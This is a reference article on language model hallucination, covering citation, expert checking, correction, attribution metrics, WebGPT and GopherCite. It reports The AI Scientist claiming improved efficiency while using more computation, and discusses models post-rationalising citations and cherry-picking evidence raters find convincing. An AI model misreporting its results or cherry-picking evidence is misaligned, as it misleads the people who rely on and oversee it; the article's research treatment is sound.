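# Human fact-checking and citation as defences against language model hallucination

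## Hallucination and the three defences that rely on people

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is wrong. A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it is supposed to be based on. Three common defences against hallucination depend on people: the model can cite sources for a reader to look up, an expert can check the text before anyone uses it, and someone can correct errors once they are found. These defences are borrowed from scholarship and publishing, which have long used footnotes, reviewers and errata, and they work only to the extent that someone reads the sources, checks the text or corrects the errors.

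### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of training, none of which requires the model to look up a claim before making it. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and picks up grammar and many facts. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts it on pairs of instructions and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide further training of the first model.

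Even flawless training text would not prevent falsehoods, for a statistical reason that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In their simplest example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different wrong dates. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but nothing in a person's name predicts a birthday, so the model depends on that particular fact appearing often enough in its training text. By this argument, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remained unseen.

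The general result compares writing with an easier task, sorting plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Any language model can do this sorting if one counts a string as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Try this on a mixture that is half valid examples and half random errors, and call the share of wrong verdicts err_iiv (for "is it valid?"). The share of errors in the model's own output, err, then obeys

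err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small wherever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with the 364 wrong dates for each correct birthday. The term δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the strings above the threshold and the total that its training text gives them. Ordinary pre-training pushes δ towards zero. When both terms are small, a model that cannot tell valid statements from errors must produce errors at a rate at least about twice its rate of wrong verdicts.

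Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while abstaining is worth zero. They propose announcing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so the same guess is worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 9 = −8 points and abstaining scores better. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that human annotators also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model trained on their preferences learns to sound sure. This is a problem for any defence that depends on readers, because the training has favoured a style that readers find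 convincing.

Whether hallucination is inevitable is in dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would leave managing and disclosing hallucination as the practical aims. Kalai and colleagues counter that a program with a fixed list of answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They argue that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training beyond pre-training. Neither group offers a system that answers every question correctly, and their positions are closer than they look, because Xu's proof requires a correct answer to every input while Kalai's program may decline to answer.

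### False statements and unsupported statements

Huang and colleagues distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the facts or have no basis in them, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instruction, the supplied text, or the answer's own logic. Their example of a factuality hallucination is a claim that building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal for which no evidence exists. Their example of a faithfulness hallucination is a summary that traces the Nile to the mountain ranges of central Africa when the passage being summarised traces it to the Great Lakes region. A reader can catch the Nile error by checking the summary against the passage, but needs outside knowledge or a search to catch the tiger error.

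A statement can also be unsupported and true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article did not give the year of the election. One model's summary correctly put it in 2016, but misnamed the candidate "Zac Goldwin". Maynez and colleagues call a detail like the year a factual hallucination, because it is true but absent from the source. They were willing to accept such additions when these improve a summary, and acknowledged that their field had no consensus on the point. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a proposal to reserve "hallucination" for a mismatch with the evidence the model should have used, and to treat factuality as a separate matter that needs an outside check.

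Conversely, a model can accurately repeat and properly cite a false claim from its source. The definition at the start of this section covers all of these cases because a person checking a text may have to compare it with both the source and the world.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a system first fetches documents and the model then writes its answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Its system split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A retriever turned the question into a vector too and picked the passages that matched it best. A generator then wrote the answer from the question and a passage. The probability of answer y to question x is roughly the sum, over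 the best passages z, of p(z|x) × p(y|x,z), so each passage counts in proportion to how well it fits the question. A person can inspect the passages, and an operator can update the system's knowledge by replacing the collection. But the generator also keeps what it learned in pre-training. When the 2020 system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, one retrieved passage weighed heavily at the start, and the model then seemed able to finish the title from memory. A passage displayed beside a claim is therefore not always its source. Kalai and colleagues point out that retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either, because right-or-wrong scoring still rewards an answer over an admission of ignorance when a search finds nothing useful.

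### The person in the loop

A human-in-the-loop arrangement requires a person to review a system's output before it takes effect. Legal writers often use the phrase more loosely. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, apply it to any individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, whether or not that person is effective. Others require "meaningful" influence, which would exclude someone who merely rubber-stamps. Crootof and colleagues omit this requirement because laws regularly place people in automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. A reviewer with two minutes per document and no access to the sources is still in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds that such arrangements often fail for reasons outside the reviewer's control, and warns against scapegoating the reviewer.

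One reason a capable reviewer may miss an error is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. The idea came from research on aviation and healthcare, long before language models. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes a standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a substitute for seeking and weighing information themselves. The bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, for instance by copying a wrong dose from a draft. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a summary leaves out an allergy and the doctor does not check the record. Fluent prose may strengthen the bias. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a coherent recommendation reduces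 the effort people put into thinking of an alternative, which makes uncritical acceptance more likely. The EU's AI Act also names automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to remain aware of it.

Reviewers should aim for appropriate reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Distrusting everything would discard correct text along with the errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is then accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Good results alone do not establish appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95 times in 100 will also be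 right 95 times, without having told good answers from bad ones. Agreement with the system is also weak evidence, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, because the person may have reached the same answer unaided.

### Where each defence acts

Suppose a pharmacist asks a language model for a two-page summary on a medicine, and the draft gives a wrong dose.

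The model adds citations while it writes the draft. Citing a source for a wrong drug dose doesn't correct the dose, but it makes the error easier to discover because a pharmacist knows where to look. This helps only if somebody opens the source and reads it. The reference can also be faulty. A fabricated reference names a work, case or page that does not exist, and a search may be enough to expose it. An unsupported citation points to a real source that does not support the claim, and a reader can discover this only by reading the source and judging it against the claim.

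Expert verification takes place after a text is drafted and before it is used. The expert compares a claim with evidence to decide whether it holds, and may draw on the cited source, other documents or professional knowledge. Verification can therefore catch omissions, which citations do not reveal. A pharmacist, for example, may notice that the summary fails to mention a dangerous interaction. But experts have little time to verify, and a professional duty to do so does not give them more.

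Correction means changing or removing text after somebody has found an error. Before release, this is ordinary editing. After release, it may take the form of an erratum, a retraction or a new version, but people may already have copied the old version or acted on it. A correction can also be incomplete. For example, an editor might change a dose in the second paragraph but leave the dosing schedule based on the old dose in the fifth.

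### A simple model of the errors left

The three defences form a chain, and a small formula helps to keep its links apart. The formula is this reference's own:

errors left = h × (1 − c × d × r)

Here h is the number of errors in the draft, c is the share of them that anyone checks, d is the share of checked errors that the checker detects, and r is the share of detected errors that somebody properly repairs. People therefore check h × c errors, detect h × c × d and properly repair h × c × d × r.

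In an invented example, one or more drafts contain h = 100 errors, with d = 0.85 and r = 0.9. If people check one error in ten (c = 0.1), the chain removes 100 × 0.1 × 0.85 × 0.9 = 7.65 errors and about 92 remain. If they check everything (c = 1), it removes 76.5 and about 24 remain. With c at 0.1, recognising every error they check (d = 1) would only reduce the remainder to 91, whereas doubling the share checked to 0.2 would reduce it to about 85. Effort therefore helps most when it raises the lowest of the three rates, and if any of them is zero, all 100 errors remain.

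The model does not count errors that someone adds during repair or correct text that a checker wrongly rejects, so it can overrate a careless editor or an over-suspicious reviewer. It also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a lethal dose. It treats its quantities as independent, but in practice they may affect each other. For example, a reviewer told to check ten times as many claims in the same hour may well detect a smaller share of the errors.

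Different kinds of evidence bear on different terms in the formula. Audits of what models write, including counts of fabricated references and unsupported citations, estimate h or some part of it. Records of whether readers open the sources bear on c. Experiments that plant known errors in a text and ask people to find them measure d, but because participants are told to check, these experiments largely fix c and cannot measure it in ordinary work. Comparisons of a text before and after revision measure r, and can also count the new errors that the formula leaves out. Citation quality affects d as well as h, because a precise reference to the right page should make an error easier to detect. Court filings and published papers with invented references prove that some errors survived every stage, but they do not show whether nobody checked the reference, somebody checked it and missed the error,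 or somebody noticed the error and failed to remove it.

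## What it means for a source to support a claim

An auditor counting unsupported citations needs a rule for what qualifies as support. Researchers have proposed several since 2021, and two of the best known can produce very different scores for the same answer. A reader may also want more from a citation than support.

### Five ways a citation can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the lighthouse in Port Ellery, an invented town, first opened. It opened in 1871, and the harbour authority's web page gives that date. A flawless answer would take the date from the page and cite the page. Each of these answers has a single fault:

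- The source does not exist. The chatbot copies the date from the harbour authority's page but credits a book that nobody wrote, *Lights of the Ellery Coast*.
- The source does not support the claim. The page also mentions that building work began in 1868. The chatbot misreads this, writes that the lighthouse opened in 1868 and cites the page.
- The citations do not cover every claim. The chatbot cites the page for the date, then adds without a citation that the tower is 34 metres tall.
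- The model did not draw on the source. The chatbot produces the date from what it learned in pre-training, then attaches the page because the same date appears there.
- The source is wrong. A misprint on the page gives the year as 1817, and the chatbot copies and cites it.

The invented book is a mild case, because a page that supports the date exists, even though the reader has no way to reach it. When a model makes up both the claim and the reference, the reader has nothing to compare the claim with.

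Readers can spot a missing citation from the answer alone, but they need a second source to catch a misprint. They cannot tell by reading whether the chatbot drew on the cited page, because the answer looks the same either way.

### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for support called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A reader applies it by putting "According to this source" in front of the claim and deciding whether the resulting sentence is right. Formally, a statement s, read at time t, is attributable to a set of passages P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters because a sentence such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2005 and is true now.

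A reader can apply the test only to a claim whose meaning is clear. In one of their examples, a user asks a system about George Harrison's first solo album and then asks how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". No source can support or contradict that sentence alone, because "he" could be anyone. "George Harrison was 25 years old" is still incomplete, because he was 25 for only one year of his life. The reader has to use the conversation to complete the claim as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released." Linguists call such a paraphrase an explicature. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the full sentence, although the reader must work out his age from the dates.

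Rashkin and colleagues turned this into a two-step task. Annotators first saw the system's output without the source and judged whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported everything in the output. The order matters because people who can see the source tend to fill in what the output left unclear. Annotators had to mark an output as not fully attributable if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a slight detail. Five people judged each example, and the majority decided.

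The "generic hearer" is an idealisation, and real annotators differ in what they know. For example, a source might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a system might state that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the figures refer to the cinema versions. Annotators could also set aside an example if its source required expert knowledge, so the published scores are a poor guide to how well the test works on a clinical trial or a court judgment. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of the source out of the standard, so a claim copied from the misprinted lighthouse page would pass.

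### Citation precision and citation recall

The AIS test gives a verdict on one claim. To score a whole answer, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, split it into sentences and calculated two proportions:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need support

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their sentence. T_ps is the number that support only part of their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. Every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", but questions to the user and the chatbot's remarks about itself do not. Both measures are needed, because an answer that cited every page on the web after each sentence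 would have high recall but very low precision. A 2023 audit of four search engines by Liu and colleagues found average recall of 51.5% and precision of 74.5%.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark designed to test citations without human judges. It uses a natural language inference model, which decides whether one text entails another. A sentence passes on recall if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, joined together, entail it. A citation passes on precision if its sentence passes on recall and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it does not entail the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations together do. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), nine later studies reused the benchmark.

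An invented answer about the lighthouse shows how far the rules can diverge. It has four sentences and five citations, A to E.

| Sentence | Citations | What the cited pages contain |
|---|---|---|
| The Port Ellery lighthouse opened in 1871 and is 34 metres tall. | A, B, C | A and B each give the date but not the height; C gives only the height |
| It has run without a keeper since 1984. | D | D gives all of this |
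| Its last keeper, Anna Voss, won a medal for bravery. | E | E names her as the last keeper but mentions no medal |
| Visitors can climb the tower on Sundays. | None | |

The citations fully support two of the four sentences, so recall is 2/4, or 50%, under both sets of rules. For precision, Liu and colleagues would count D as full support. They would also count A, B and C, because together they support the first sentence, though none does so alone. They would not count E, because the claim about the medal has no support. Precision is (1 + 3)/5, or 80%.

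ALCE also accepts D and rejects E, but it treats the first sentence differently. A and B both give the date, so the sentence is still supported if either one is removed. ALCE therefore counts both as irrelevant, even though removing both would leave the date unsupported. It accepts C because no other page gives the height. Precision is 2/5, or 40%, half the figure that Liu's rule gives.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE can wrongly penalise partial support, which no available program could reliably recognise. When they asked people to rate citations, they used another rule, which counts a partly supporting page whenever the sentence's citations together support it. That rule would accept a page with only the date even if another cited page had both the date and the height, whereas Liu and colleagues would reject it. The two studies also differ on sentences that need no support. If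 the answer ended with "Would you like directions?", Liu's recall would stay at 50%, but ALCE's would fall to 40% because it counts every sentence. A precision or recall figure means little without the rule used to calculate it, and figures from different studies may not be comparable.

An answer can also score high on both measures and still be poor. Gao and colleagues used the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer and cited that result. Precision and recall were both 98.7%, but the answers contained only 18.9% of the facts that a good answer should include, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. The measures also don't give more weight to the claim the reader asked about. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model attached five citation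 marks to the words "novel" and "the choice", and none to "three months".

### Correct citations and faithful citations

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the statement. For a citation to be faithful, the system must also have retrieved the source, and the source must have causally influenced the statement. Some earlier papers use "faithfulness" to mean only that the source supports the statement.

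Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany. One retrieved document states this, and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model took its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. The model may instead answer from memory and then look for a document that matches, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. If it then cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the nightlife document, which contains the word "Berlin" but does not support the claim.

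They tested for it with Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation. They took a few words from one of its answers, added them to a document that did not otherwise support the point, and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 57% of cases if it had previously marked the document as relevant but not cited it, in 55% if it had already cited the document for something else, and in 12% if the document was random.

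Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found a flaw in part of this design. A document that the model has already cited for another sentence is likely to be cited again whether or not anyone alters it. In their own experiment, every such document was cited again without any added words, so little can be concluded from the 55% figure. This objection does not apply to the 57% figure, but when they repeated that test on a smaller model, the rates were between 2.9% and 14.8% across four sets of questions. They also scored it more strictly, counting a citation only if it was attached to the matching sentence. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After they copied four words of the answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer and cited that summary.

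Such tests show that a model may choose its citation by matching words. They do not show that the answer came from memory, since the model could have read the Ledger article and then picked the wrong label. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested this more directly by replacing a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the retrieved passages and asking the question again. An answer with the false date came from the passages, and one with the original date came from memory. Across six small open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that the test could classify came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, much as the other claims did. The share of claims from memory depends on the false date used. For one model it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than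 a century, perhaps because an absurd date makes the passage easier to disregard.

Faithfulness often doesn't matter to a checker who reads the cited page and can judge it. If a reliable page gives 1871 as the opening date, the reader has good grounds to believe it, however the chatbot got the date. A page's value as evidence depends on how its author knew the date, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage which did not produce a claim cannot confirm it. Their worry is more justified when a model searches only for sources that agree with the claim, since it may pass over a better source that contradicts it.

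Faithfulness matters more to people who cannot check everything. A reader who checks five citations and trusts the other fifty assumes that the same process produced them all. If the model wrote well-known facts from memory and found matching pages afterwards, five good citations for such facts are weak evidence that the citation for an obscure one is good. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) discusses readers who lack the expertise to assess the documents and so rely on citations to show where the answer came from. An operator who replaces an old drug guideline with a new one also needs the model to use the new text, because an answer from memory may repeat the old dose. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes models that cite a real and accurate legal authority on which their verdict does not depend. A lawyer who checks the cited case will find nothing wrong with it, but may wrongly expect the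 model's verdict to change if a court overturns that case.

### Hard cases

A claim may need two sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. The pages together support the sentence, so both citations count. But two pages may not support a conclusion that the writer draws by combining them and that neither page contains. Suppose one page reports that a drug lowers blood pressure and another that lower blood pressure prevents strokes. The claim "According to these pages, the drug prevents strokes" goes beyond both, because the drug might have another effect that cancels the benefit. Rashkin and colleagues told annotators to make no assumptions beyond the text, so this claim should fail even though each half of the argument has a source.

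Paraphrase often drops a hedge. If a paper reports that a treatment "may reduce" pain in some patients, a summary that it "reduces pain" makes a stronger claim than the source does and fails the AIS test. Liu's raters might call the support partial, but with no other source to supply the missing support, the sentence would still fail on recall and its citation on precision. Adding a hedge is usually harmless, since a source that establishes that a treatment works also supports the claim that it may work.

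A true claim with the wrong source fails every test of support. A checker who finds nothing about the capital in the nightlife document might delete a correct sentence when they should replace the citation. A false claim that its source supports is more dangerous because it passes these tests. The misprinted date of 1817, for example, is attributable and would count towards both precision and recall.

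### Linking every key claim to its evidence

These problems grow with the length of the text. A deep research agent searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with many citations, some for conclusions that combine several sources. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that every key claim in such a report should link to the specific evidence for it, a property it calls claim-level auditability. A reviewer should be able to verify a claim with far less effort than it took to produce.

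They propose storing the report as a graph. Each source has an entry with its address, the relevant excerpt and the time of retrieval. Further entries record the claims and the reasoning steps that lead to them, and labelled links show whether one entry supports, contradicts or refines another. Four measures then describe the result:

- Provenance coverage is the share of claims that a reader can trace all the way back to sources.
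- Provenance soundness is the share of claim–source pairs in which the source entails the claim strongly enough to pass a chosen threshold.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- Audit effort is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

Provenance soundness resembles citation precision but makes no allowance for partial support. In the lighthouse answer, only D supports its whole sentence alone, so the score would be 1/5. If the system split the first sentence into one claim about the date and another about the height, A, B and C would each fully support one of those claims, and the score would rise to 4/5. How much text counts as one claim therefore affects the score as much as the formula does. Disclosing contradictions could also help with false claims that have a supporting source, provided the agent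 finds another source that contradicts them.

Rasheed and colleagues illustrate the need with The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers about them. It tried to reduce the resources used in training and reported "improved training efficiency", although its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer. Evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to find the discrepancy. Rasheed and colleagues argue that a log of the agent's actions is not enough, because the logs recorded what ran but not why the system treated higher accuracy as efficiency. They answer objections that graphs require too many resources and that checking slows the agent down by arguing that finding errors after publication takes more time and resources. They also expect the need to remain as models improve, because a reader of a correct report still has to know which source supports which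 claim.

The paper is a proposal and does not test whether people verify reports faster with such a graph. It also does not solve the problem of faithfulness. An agent that records its own reasoning steps can add a plausible step afterwards, just as it can attach a matching citation.

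## How language models are made to cite

The way a language model writes does not ensure that the books and web pages it cites exist. Developers have therefore linked models to real documents before, during or after the writing of an answer. Each method rules out some errors but leaves others for readers to find, including errors in the sources themselves.

### WebGPT: collecting quotations while browsing

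In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) connected OpenAI's GPT-3 to a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary that included the question and the text on the current page. It replied with a command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote. When the model quoted a passage, the program saved it, along with the page's title and domain name, only if the words appeared on the page. After browsing, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved quotations, citing them with bracketed numbers.

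The training had four steps:

1. Contractors used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Most questions came from ELI5, a collection of requests for simple explanations on Reddit.
2. Contractors compared about 21,500 pairs of answers and recorded which answer in each pair was better.
3. A reward model learned from about 16,000 of these comparisons to score an answer together with its quotations. If one answer scored a point higher than another, people would prefer it about 73% of the time.
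4. The system wrote 64 answers to each new question and returned the one with the highest score.

Nakano and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Raters preferred the result to the model trained only by imitation 58% of the time, compared with 68% for picking the best of 64 answers. Combining the two methods added little.

Raters preferred the best system's answers to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The researchers removed the citations for the Reddit comparison because Reddit answers seldom have any, so the 69% does not measure citation quality.

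The browser prevented the model from inventing pages or quotations. But the model still wrote the answer in its own words, and Nakano and colleagues found that its remaining falsehoods were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining what it had read. It also chose the bracketed citation numbers itself, so it could attach a real quotation to the wrong sentence.

### Why citations make human feedback affordable

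The citations were mainly meant to help the raters. A rater may need expertise and hours of reading to decide which of two answers about, say, the causes of inflation is more accurate. Checking whether a few quotations support an answer is much less work. Clear instructions for this check are also easier to write, which should make raters agree more often and so make each rating more useful for training.

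Nakano and colleagues told contractors that they did not need to research the questions. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or it was common knowledge. Each comparison took about ten minutes, so 21,500 would take roughly 3,600 hours, compared with 21,500 hours if each took an hour. Pairs of contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons, counting a comparison as half an agreement when only one of them called it a tie.

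The argument is plausible, but the experiment does not show how much time the quotations saved, because no group of raters judged the same answers without them. Ten minutes is also a long time for a single rating. The contractors were mostly graduates, and their instructions were to consider whether each source was trustworthy as well as whether each claim was supported.

### GopherCite: exact quotation and the option to abstain

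Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave raters even less to read in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their system, GopherCite, used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model. It sent the user's question to Google Search, read the resulting pages and produced a short claim, the title of one page and a quotation from that page.

The model could word the claim freely, but once it began the quotation, the program blocked any token that didn't match the text of the pages. Without this restriction, the model copied quotations perfectly about 75% of the time after the first round of training.

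No suitable training set existed, so the researchers showed Gopher a few examples, had it write tens of thousands of candidate answers, and paid people to pick out the good ones. They first trained Gopher on about 5,000 of the good answers. They then trained a reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers that raters had compared, and used it for reinforcement learning. Raters judged new answers from the improved model, and the researchers went through this cycle six times.

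Raters judged whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. A quotation can support an answer that isn't a reasonable reply. For example, when asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. A quotation supported this claim, but the claim doesn't explain why the seeds are there.

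On 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the system's first answer passed both tests 50% of the time. When the system chose the best of 64 attempts, that rose to 80%, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence compiled by people. On 121 ELI5 questions, the best version of the system reached 67%. Both samples are small, with margins of error of six or seven percentage points.

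Menick and colleagues also had the system reply "I don't know" when the reward model scored its best answer below a chosen threshold. When the system attempted 70% of the questions, the share of its answers that passed rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and 80% on ELI5. For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, this means about 63 good answers and 7 bad ones, compared with 80 good and 20 bad if it answers everything. Abstaining therefore loses 17 good answers to avoid 13 bad ones, which is worthwhile if the harm from a bad answer is more than about 1.3 times the benefit of a good one.

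GopherCite excludes misquotation, but a claim can still go beyond its quotation. It can also misrepresent where the claim came from, because the model writes the claim first and the evidence second. With c standing for the pages it has read, the probability of a response is

P(answer, evidence | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(evidence | answer, question, c)

The second factor is the probability of a quotation given an existing answer. This does not prevent post-rationalisation, and Menick and colleagues say they do not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects why the model made the claim.

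### What raters cannot see

GopherCite's raters saw the quotation and the page title, but not the page's address or the surrounding text. Their instructions were not to search and, in the Wikipedia task, to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. The reward model also received only the chosen quotation. Training therefore rewarded evidence that looked convincing by itself, regardless of what the model had left out.

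Menick and colleagues warn that an answer can cite one study when several others have failed to replicate it. A rater who sees only the first study would reasonably mark the answer as supported. Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure encourages a model to cherry-pick whatever raters will find convincing, and they expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

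The WebGPT paper also describes a small test of a related problem, questions that take a false belief for granted. The test covered 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, with a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming question about each. WebGPT tended to give inaccurate answers more often to affirming questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", but the sample was too small to be conclusive. There was no clear sign that its answers adopted the question's stance.

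A quotation can mislead even when it isn't cherry-picked. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% truthful when compared with a list of correct answers. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Gopher without citations was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful and GopherCite almost always answered. The two systems gave answers that were both truthful and informative at nearly the same rate, 22.2% and 21.2%, so on these questions the quotations made answers easier to defend but not more accurate.

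One cause is that nobody publishes a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, so a model that must quote something can't find a quote to support the true answer. The model did better when asked how much of their brain people use, because articles debunk the ten per cent myth. Many other negative claims are also hard to support with a quote. To support the statement that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a writer would have to list every president's occupations.

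WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, where 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to Bing's filtering and their instruction to prefer trustworthy sources. One of WebGPT's answers was still that wishes can come true "by the power of thought".

Neither team measured cherry-picking directly, which would require raters to have read the evidence that the model left out. Both suggest debate as a remedy, in which a second model searches for quotations against the claim, but neither tested it. The original argument holds for whether a quotation supports a claim, which raters can judge with little effort by reading the quotation. Whether the claim is true also depends on evidence that the raters never see, so feedback on truth still takes a lot of work.

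### Citing passages inline

WebGPT and GopherCite both needed thousands of human ratings. Gao and colleagues got models to cite through instructions alone, partly because there were too few worked examples to train them on. In their ALCE experiments, they gave the model numbered passages from a search, and it put the relevant numbers in brackets as it wrote.

A citation number can refer only to a passage on the list, and a simple program can reject any number that isn't on it. This prevents fabricated references as long as the software displays the passage itself. The design doesn't ensure that the passage supports the sentence, that every sentence has a citation, or that the model used the passage.

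The ALCE method may also leave readers with a lot of text to check. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) applied it to Google's Gemini model with whole documents as the sources. When Gemini answered questions, the citations for an average sentence pointed to 2,153 tokens of text, and 27% of sentences had no citation.

### Choosing the evidence first

Slobodkin and colleagues proposed reversing GopherCite's order, so that the evidence comes before the sentence. Their method has three steps:

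1. The model copies short relevant extracts from the documents. A program searches the documents for each extract and discards any that it cannot find.
2. The model sorts the extracts into ordered groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. The model writes one sentence at a time from the next group and the sentences already written. The extracts in the group become the citation for that sentence.

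The researchers compared inline citation with a version that merged the second and third steps. Raters judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence, and the researchers recorded how long it took to check a text.

| Task | Method | Sentences fully supported | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising several documents | Inline citation | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summarising several documents | Evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
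| Answering questions | Inline citation | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answering questions | Evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

Choosing the evidence first cut checking time by 53% for summaries and 41% for answers, so readers could check roughly twice as many summaries in the same time. But the citations for summaries also became less complete. Of 109 sentences that raters called unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the extract or an adjacent one. The model probably included these details because it could still see the text around each extract while writing. Slobodkin and colleagues note that a reader can open the full document, although doing so uses up some of the time saved.

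The method prevents a model from writing a sentence first and then looking for a source to cite. It doesn't prove that the sentence came from the extract, since a model that already has an answer in memory could select extracts to match. It also doesn't prevent one-sided selection, and a short extract may leave out a qualification in the next paragraph. The method is slower and uses more computing power because each step needs a separate call to the model.

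### Attaching sources afterwards

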